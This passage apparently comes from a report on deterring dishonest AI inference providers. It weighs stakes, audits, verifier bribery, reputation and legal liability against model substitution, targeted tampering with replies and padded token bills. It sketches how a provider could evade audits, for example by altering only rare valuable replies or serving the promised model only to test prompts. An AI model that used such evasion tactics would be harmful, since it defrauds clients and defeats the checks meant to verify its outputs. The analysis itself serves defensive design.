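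The paper proposes a compromise with three parts. The service audits a provider more often if its outputs, response times or disagreements with other providers look suspicious. It slashes a larger share of the stake if the provider has a worse record. It can also still slash the stake for a period after the provider asks to withdraw, for example 200 rounds.

In simulations that deliberately started with weak penalties, this reduced the profit from the strongest forms of cheating by 31% to 54%. With a basic slashing rate of 20%, cheating heavily and then leaving was no longer profitable on average, but the best steady rate of cheating still made a 2.9% profit. At 30%, that profit disappeared too.

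The guarantee covers only providers that cheat at a steady rate above a chosen minimum, which is 10% in the paper's example settings. A provider that alters ten replies in a million is far below that minimum and would also raise little suspicion.

### A stake against one diverted payment

For a targeted tamperer, $\Delta$ is whatever the altered reply brings in. If a diverted payment is worth $100,000 and the service still audits 1% of replies and slashes 20%, the provider must stake $50 million. More frequent audits or harsher slashing bring the figure down:

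| Audit rate | Stake if the service slashes 20% | Stake if it slashes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 million | $10 million |
| 10% | $5 million | $1 million |
| Every payment | $500,000 | $100,000 |

At $\delta = 0.95$, the correction for a shrinking stake adds another $1.9 million to the $50 million.

Alves and colleagues assume that a cheater that is caught also forfeits its gain. They call cheating on EigenAI unprofitable "for any reasonable challenge probability", but whether it is unprofitable depends on the size of the gain. If the service can slash $20,000 and the altered reply is worth $100,000, cheating is profitable unless the chance of a successful challenge is above 83%.

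A large cloud company could post $50 million, but that is a lot of money for these networks. When Eigen Labs launched its cloud platform, the investment firm a16z bought $70 million of its tokens, according to Blockworks' *EigenCloud launches aiming to bring verifiability to everything* (2025). CoinLab's *Restaking and slashing risks explained* puts all restaked money at $6.81 billion on November 25, 2026, enough for 136 stakes of that size if nobody reused any of it.

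Locking up the stake also costs the provider the return it could earn elsewhere. At 5% a year, a $50 million stake costs $2.5 million a year. That is a quarter of a cent per reply for a provider with a billion replies a year, and $2.50 per reply for one with a million. The higher figure is more than a full cryptographic proof of each reply would cost at the FlashProve prices given earlier.

Even this stake covers only one theft at a time. A provider that diverted 1,000 such payments on its last day would gain $100 million and could lose at most $50 million. Restaking makes the problem worse, because the provider might cheat several services at once and lose the same deposit only once. A service could limit this by capping the total value of payments that a provider handles before the challenge period ends, but it would need to know what each reply is worth.

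### Verifiers who do not check

Recomputing replies to check them costs money. If nearly all providers are honest, a verifier can save that money by approving every reply without checking, and it will nearly always be right. This creates the verifier's dilemma, in which better deterrence gives verifiers less reason to check and so makes cheating safer.

Bounties help only if they are large compared with the cost of checking. Suppose a challenger receives 10% of what the service slashes, and regenerating a reply to check it costs 1 cent. With the $4 stake from the usual test, the service slashes 80 cents and the challenger gets 8 cents, so random checking pays only if more than one reply in eight is false. With the $50 million stake, the bounty is $1 million, and checking pays if more than one reply in 100 million is false. A large stake can attract enough checking to find very rare tampering,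 if outsiders can read the records. EigenAI encrypts them, so a challenger needs the help of the network's verifiers. Alves and colleagues suggest paying for light audits out of usage fees, which would fund some checking even when nobody cheats.

Wang and colleagues require verifiers to show that they did the work. Each verifier commits to the numbers it computed, and the blockchain program then picks random positions at which the verifier must reveal its values. A verifier that skipped the computation will almost certainly give wrong values and lose money. Verifiers also cannot copy each other's numbers from the blockchain, because everyone commits before anyone reveals.

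Collusion is harder to prevent. VeriLLM pays verifiers 6 units for agreeing with the majority and fines them 2 for disagreeing, so the only honest verifier on a corrupt committee is fined for a correct verdict unless a larger committee overturns the majority's. A provider can bribe most of a committee with small sums, because the bribed verifiers still collect their normal rewards. Random selection makes it hard to know in advance whom to bribe, and the paper assumes that most verifiers in the network remain honest. That assumption is more plausible when a false reply saves the provider a fraction of a cent than when it is worth $100,000 and the provider can share the proceeds.

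A provider may also own some of the verifiers. Each verifier needs its own stake, but a provider that has already locked up $50 million can probably afford many.

### Honest providers that lose their stake

A large stake makes every false alarm expensive. If an audit wrongly fails an honest reply with probability $f$, the provider's average loss per reply is $c f \alpha S$. The service chose the stake so that $c\alpha S$ equals the gain $G$ it wants to deter, so the average loss is

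$$c f \alpha S = fG$$

The audit rate drops out. A service that audits less often needs a larger stake, and the two effects cancel.

VeriLLM's check detected 99.85% of the attacks that Wang and colleagues tried, but it also flagged 1.9% of honest runs because of numerical differences between machines. None of the other settings they tested brought the false alarm rate below 1.1%. At a rate of 1.9%, a fine large enough to deter a provider from cheating to save 0.8 cents would cost an honest provider about 0.015 cents per reply on average, which it can easily absorb. A fine large enough to deter cheating for a gain of $100,000 would cost it $1,900 per reply. Reducing that to a tenth of a cent would require a false alarm rate of one in 100 million.

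An appeal like VeriLLM's can correct some of these errors, but not if the larger committee's machines differ from the provider's in the same way. EigenAI tries to avoid them with deterministic software. In 10,000 test runs on H100 GPUs, every output matched exactly. This is a strong result, but it is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the average loss would be $30 per reply if the fine had to deter a $100,000 gain.

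Exact matching can also penalize providers that run the right model. Alves and colleagues found that runs on the older A100 GPU never matched those on the H100, so a provider that used the wrong GPU would fail every audit even with the right model. During testing, they also traced some mismatches to faulty memory and fixed the problem by turning on error correction. In a live service, an honest provider with a bad memory chip could have lost its stake.

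A service could reserve large penalties for errors that someone profited from, but a blockchain program can compare two outputs far more easily than it can judge who benefited. People would have to make that judgement, which would bring back much of the delay and argument that automatic slashing was meant to avoid.

### Small providers

A small company with a few GPUs might be able to stake $20,000. If the service audits 1% of replies and slashes 20% of the stake when it catches tampering, that deters a provider from tampering with a reply to gain up to $40. This is ample to deter model substitution, but it gives almost no protection to a client that lets an agent make payments.

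Small providers could borrow stake from restakers, but if a provider cheated, it would keep the gain and the lenders would bear the loss, so the penalty would no longer deter the provider. Lenders would want protection, such as a contract or a requirement that the provider put up part of the stake itself, and would probably prefer companies they already know. Large stakes would therefore favour large providers. Wang and colleagues designed VeriLLM partly to make AI less dependent on a few dominant companies, and stakes large enough to deter targeted tampering would work against that aim.

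A service could instead match requests to providers' stakes, sending ordinary questions to small providers and requests that involve payments to providers with more to lose. Trusted hardware is another option. Eigen Labs' *Cost-Efficient Private AI Inference on Verified Macs* describes a public trial in which people serve AI models from their own Apple computers. The system uses hardware verification to check the machines and encrypts requests so that the owners cannot read them, which makes it harder for an owner to pick out a valuable reply to alter.

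## Reputation and legal liability as deterrents

Most AI providers post no deposit. A provider that clients catch tampering stands to lose future business instead, and perhaps a court case.

### What future business is worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the fear of losing customers is enough by itself to keep a seller honest, with no court to enforce its promises. In their model, a seller that cheats anyone loses all its customers in the next period. If a cheating seller cannot also expand its sales, their condition for honesty simplifies to

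$$\frac{\pi}{r} \ge G$$

where $\pi$ is the profit from one period of honest trade, $r$ is the interest rate per period and $G$ is the extra profit from one period of cheating. The left side is what all future honest profits are worth today.

Suppose the provider from the earlier examples sends a million replies a month. Each costs it 1 cent and sells for 1.2 cents, so it earns $2,000 a month. Using the cheaper model for every reply would save it another $8,000 a month. At an interest rate of 1% a month, its future profits are worth $200,000, so it would lose far more than it gained by cheating if every client found out and left within a month. Even a profit of $80 a month would be enough to deter it, because its future profits would then be worth $8,000, as much as it could save by cheating for a month.

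But if competition pushes the price down to 1 cent, the provider earns no profit and has nothing to lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler conclude that reputation works only if buyers pay more than the lowest price an honest seller could survive on. They also count as a deterrent any investment that a disgraced firm could not recover, such as the cost of advertising its name. A host of open-weight models may have few such investments, because it can resell its GPUs or stop renting them, and its rivals sell the same models.

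Future profits are also worth less to a provider that may not stay in business. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* estimates a daily exit rate of 0.5% to 1.5% for one blockchain platform. If AI hosts left the business at that rate, the provider could expect only 67 to 200 more days of profit, worth $4,400 to $13,300. That would make the $8,000 from a month of cheating much more tempting.

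The model also assumes that cheating is always detected. If the client audits 1% of replies and the provider alters one, the provider's expected loss is 1% of $200,000, or $2,000. That would not deter a provider from diverting a $100,000 payment.

### Buyers who cannot judge what they bought

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers learn the quality of a product by using it, which is true of what economists call experience goods, such as wine. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for products whose quality may remain unclear even after use. A car owner who pays a mechanic to replace a part may never know whether the part needed replacing, or even whether the mechanic replaced it.

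Sarantinos (2026), in *The Graded Kilobyte*, calls AI inference "largely a credence good", because a buyer often cannot tell subtly wrong code from correct code. Some faults are obvious, such as a tool call in the wrong format, but a client who doesn't notice that a plausible recommendation has been altered has no reason to switch providers.

Billing is even harder for clients to judge. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", and the provider could report and charge for four. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) shows that charging per token rewards this misreporting, and proposes charging per character instead. That removes the gain from misreporting tokens, so deterring it no longer requires a penalty. But it works only for this form of overcharging, and no pricing rule could remove the gain from a diverted payment.

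*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a form of overcharging that even the best audit cannot reliably detect. Some services have a model work through a problem several times, compare the answers and stop once a preset rule is met. A dishonest provider can generate extra attempts and reorder them so that each appears necessary, which makes the bill look statistically the same as an honest one.

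An experiment in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) suggests that reputation does little in such markets. Its 936 participants traded as buyers and sellers under 16 sets of rules. In half of these, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but this had little effect on how well the market worked, while making sellers liable for insufficient quality had a large effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers still often supplied insufficient quality when the rules allowed it.

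Buyers in the experiment could see afterwards whether the purchase had solved their problem, while a client who receives a subtly altered reply may not be able to tell. But the buyers did not know how a seller had treated anyone else, so the experiment did not test the public disgrace that Klein and Leffler had in mind. Liability was also much stronger than in real life, because the rules prevented sellers from supplying insufficient quality, which no court can do.

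In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), when AI models did the buying and selling, only liability solved the problem in one-off trades. AI buyers did not trust AI sellers and approached them only when doing so was clearly the best choice. Clients that let software choose a provider for each request may face a similar market.

### When only one client is the victim

Customers can punish a provider only if they hear about the tampering and believe it. Suppose a provider expects $200,000 of future profit, split equally among 100 clients, and alters one client's payment. If only the victim leaves, the provider loses $2,000. If the victim has a 1% chance of noticing, the expected loss is $20.

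Several things keep news of tampering from spreading. The victim may not want to admit that it lost money, and the provider may sue for defamation if the victim accuses it without proof. Other clients who test the service will find nothing wrong, because the provider never altered their replies. A marketplace that collects complaints has a similar problem. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* points out that reputation systems usually treat feedback as accurate, while a platform may see only noisy and biased complaints.

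Sarantinos, who works at the company Veltisto, proposes independent graders to do what individual buyers cannot. A grader would mix test requests with known answers into normal traffic, at a rate of about 0.05%, then send more business to the best providers and exclude the worst. A million replies would include about 500 tests, enough to expose frequent use of a much weaker model but probably not ten replies altered for one client. Buyers would also have to trust the grader, because grading is also a credence good.

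Quality tests can shift business between hosts. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that the quality of the same open-weight model varies between hosts and over time. Its routing system tests hosts on each type of task. In a live trial, the system moved traffic from an expensive host to a much cheaper one that had passed the tests. Published comparisons can also lead to repairs. For example, Moonshot's tests of Kimi K2 hosts helped vLLM's developers fix faulty tool calls.

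### New names and hidden suppliers

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know who made the product and that a disgraced firm cannot return to the industry under a new name. If buyers cannot tell sellers apart, one seller's cheating harms the reputation of all of them, so each has less reason to be honest.

Neither assumption holds for the shadow APIs. Only one of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues studied had a valid company registration. These services often have no terms of service or other legal documents, and customers may pay an individual through Alipay or WeChat. Most run on free relay software, so an operator could probably close one service and open another at little cost. The operator would lose its customers, but new ones would have no way to connect the new service with the old one.

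A better-known provider can conceal its identity by serving requests through a reseller. If one host forwards requests to another without telling clients, they see only the first host's name, so a supplier that has lost its own customers can still earn money from the first host's customers. OpenRouter is now checking network paths for hosts that forward requests to third parties.

### The providers that OpenRouter removed

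OpenRouter dropped three providers in November 2026, which shows how quickly a provider can lose business after exposure. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that HD Moore's test with planted credentials, described earlier, covered nearly two million prompts between July and November. His team at the security company Dragos found that attackers were stealing data from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them.

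OpenRouter announced the removals on November 22. It also took 125 endpoints off its list of endpoints with zero data retention, which do not routinely store prompts and replies after answering. It took some of the 125 off only as a precaution. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter had still not named the three removed providers by December 1. They may not be the same three companies whose breaches Dragos found.

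According to Miller, Phala was apparently one of those removed. It had received 40 to 75 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter, most of its traffic, and received none after November 11.

The case concerned how providers handled clients' data, not whether they altered outputs. An altered reply doesn't raise an alarm the way stolen credentials do when a thief uses them. The case shows that a large relay can solve part of the communication problem, because its decision to drop a provider can take away thousands of customers at once, even if they never hear the details. But Phala carried at most about 0.3% of OpenRouter's traffic, by Miller's figures, and a relay might hesitate longer before dropping a provider that carried 10%.

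Phala was the victim of a break-in, so its loss of business may also give other hosts a reason not to disclose an intrusion that they discover before anyone else does.

### Suing for breach of contract

A client that sues for breach of contract generally has to show what the provider promised, that the provider broke that promise, and what loss resulted. The client does not have to prove intent. But if the contract only names a model and lets the provider change the service, the provider can argue that it never promised a particular precision or version.

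Standard terms for online services also limit what a client can recover. They often provide the service "as is", exclude indirect losses and cap damages at the fees paid over the previous year. A client that buys 100,000 replies a year at 1.2 cents each pays $1,200. If an altered reply diverts $100,000, the client could recover little more than 1% of its loss under such a cap. Courts may set these limits aside if the client can prove fraud. California law, for example, does not let a party contract out of responsibility for its own fraud.

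When a provider substitutes a different model, each client loses too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Thousands of clients could share the cost by suing together, but many contracts require individual arbitration.

Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not. In the earlier audit example, a reply that failed two independent checks was about 91% likely to be altered, which might be enough, although judges can be wary of purely statistical evidence. A reply that failed only the first check was about 1% likely to be altered, which is clearly not enough. A lawsuit can produce better evidence than any outside test, because a court can order the provider to hand over its logs and internal messages. This doesn't help if the provider, like Prime Intellect, never logged its requests.

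### Deceptive claims

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decision. It does not have to prove intent, so a host that advertises one model and serves another could break the law even if it blames a configuration error.

The FTC has applied this rule to AI products. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when it scored 53% in independent testing. The resulting order bars Workado from making such claims without evidence. The case concerned advertised accuracy rather than substituted or altered replies, but a claim about which model answers a request can also be tested.

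The FTC's powers have limits as a deterrent. Clients cannot sue under section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to recover money for victims. A first offence often leads to an order to stop, with fines only if the company breaks the order. Many US states have similar laws that do let customers sue.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans claims and omissions that mislead the average consumer into a purchase they would not otherwise have made. It also lets courts and authorities require a trader to provide evidence for a factual claim, and treat the claim as false if the trader does not. A provider accused of substituting a different model might then have to show which model it ran, even though the client could see only text. For violations across several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in those countries.

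However, the directive protects people acting outside their trade or profession. A company that rents a model for its business has to rely on its contract or on weaker rules against misleading advertising.

These laws are better suited to deterring constant tampering, because a false claim made to every customer is the kind of case a regulator would take up. If a provider altered only ten replies, a regulator would be much less likely to hear about it, and the provider's public claims would still be true of almost every reply it sent.

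### Fraud and computer crime

Deliberately charging for one model while running another could be fraud. US prosecutors can charge someone with wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, for intentionally lying about something important to get money through electronic communications. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not show that the defendant meant to cause the victim a financial loss, so a provider could not escape liability just by arguing that the model it actually ran was worth the price.

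Intent is difficult to prove beyond reasonable doubt. Zhang and colleagues note that a mismatch between the advertised model and its fingerprint does not establish what the operator intended. Internal messages about hiding the model switch would be much stronger evidence, as would a payment to the tamperer's account.

Computer crime laws are a better fit for intruders. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who break into a computer or deliberately damage its data or programs without permission. An intruder who replaces a model could violate it both ways. Employees are harder to prosecute, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people who are allowed to see information do not break the law's access rules merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Prosecutors would have to show that the employee entered an off-limits part of the system or caused unauthorised damage.

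A provider has permission to use its own servers, so changing a supplier's name in a reply would not normally count as breaking into a computer, but sending a command that installs malicious software on the client's machine could count as one. The same alteration may therefore fall under different laws depending on who made it and what the client's software did with it.

### Large providers and their employees

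Reputation is a much stronger deterrent for a large company. If a provider expects $1 billion of future profit and would lose all of it in a scandal, even a 0.01% chance of exposure is enough to offset a gain of $100,000. Auditing 1% of replies with a good check would raise that chance to about 1%. The management of such a company therefore seems to have little reason to approve the theft of one payment.

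A provider's size does less to deter cost cutting, because the savings grow with the business. In the earlier example, using a cheaper model for 30% of replies cut the computing bill by 24%. A provider that spends $1 billion a year on inference would save $240 million a year.

Artola Velasco and colleagues warn that companies often break contracts and risk their reputations when the gain is large enough, citing the car industry's falsified emissions data. Volkswagen, one of the best-known names in the industry, fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised official tests and reduced pollution only during them. A dishonest inference provider might similarly use the promised model only for test prompts. The scandal eventually cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion, but only after the practice had gone on for years.

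A large provider also has many employees who could reveal tampering. Substituting models across a whole service would involve the engineers who deploy them and probably the people who plan computing capacity and pay the bills. If 30 people knew and each had an independent 5% chance of revealing it, there would be a 79% chance that at least one did. In practice their decisions are not independent, since colleagues may have similar loyalties and fears and may all own company stock. At Volkswagen, road tests by outside researchers led to the discovery of the emissions cheating.

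The law gives whistleblowers some encouragement. A 2019 EU directive protects workers who report violations of consumer protection rules and certain other laws, and requires companies with 50 or more workers to set up a reporting channel. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, but only for violations of securities law, such as misleading investors.

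Selective tampering needs far fewer people. One engineer with access to the servers could alter ten replies without telling anyone, and colleagues could report it only if they saw the change in the company's own logs.
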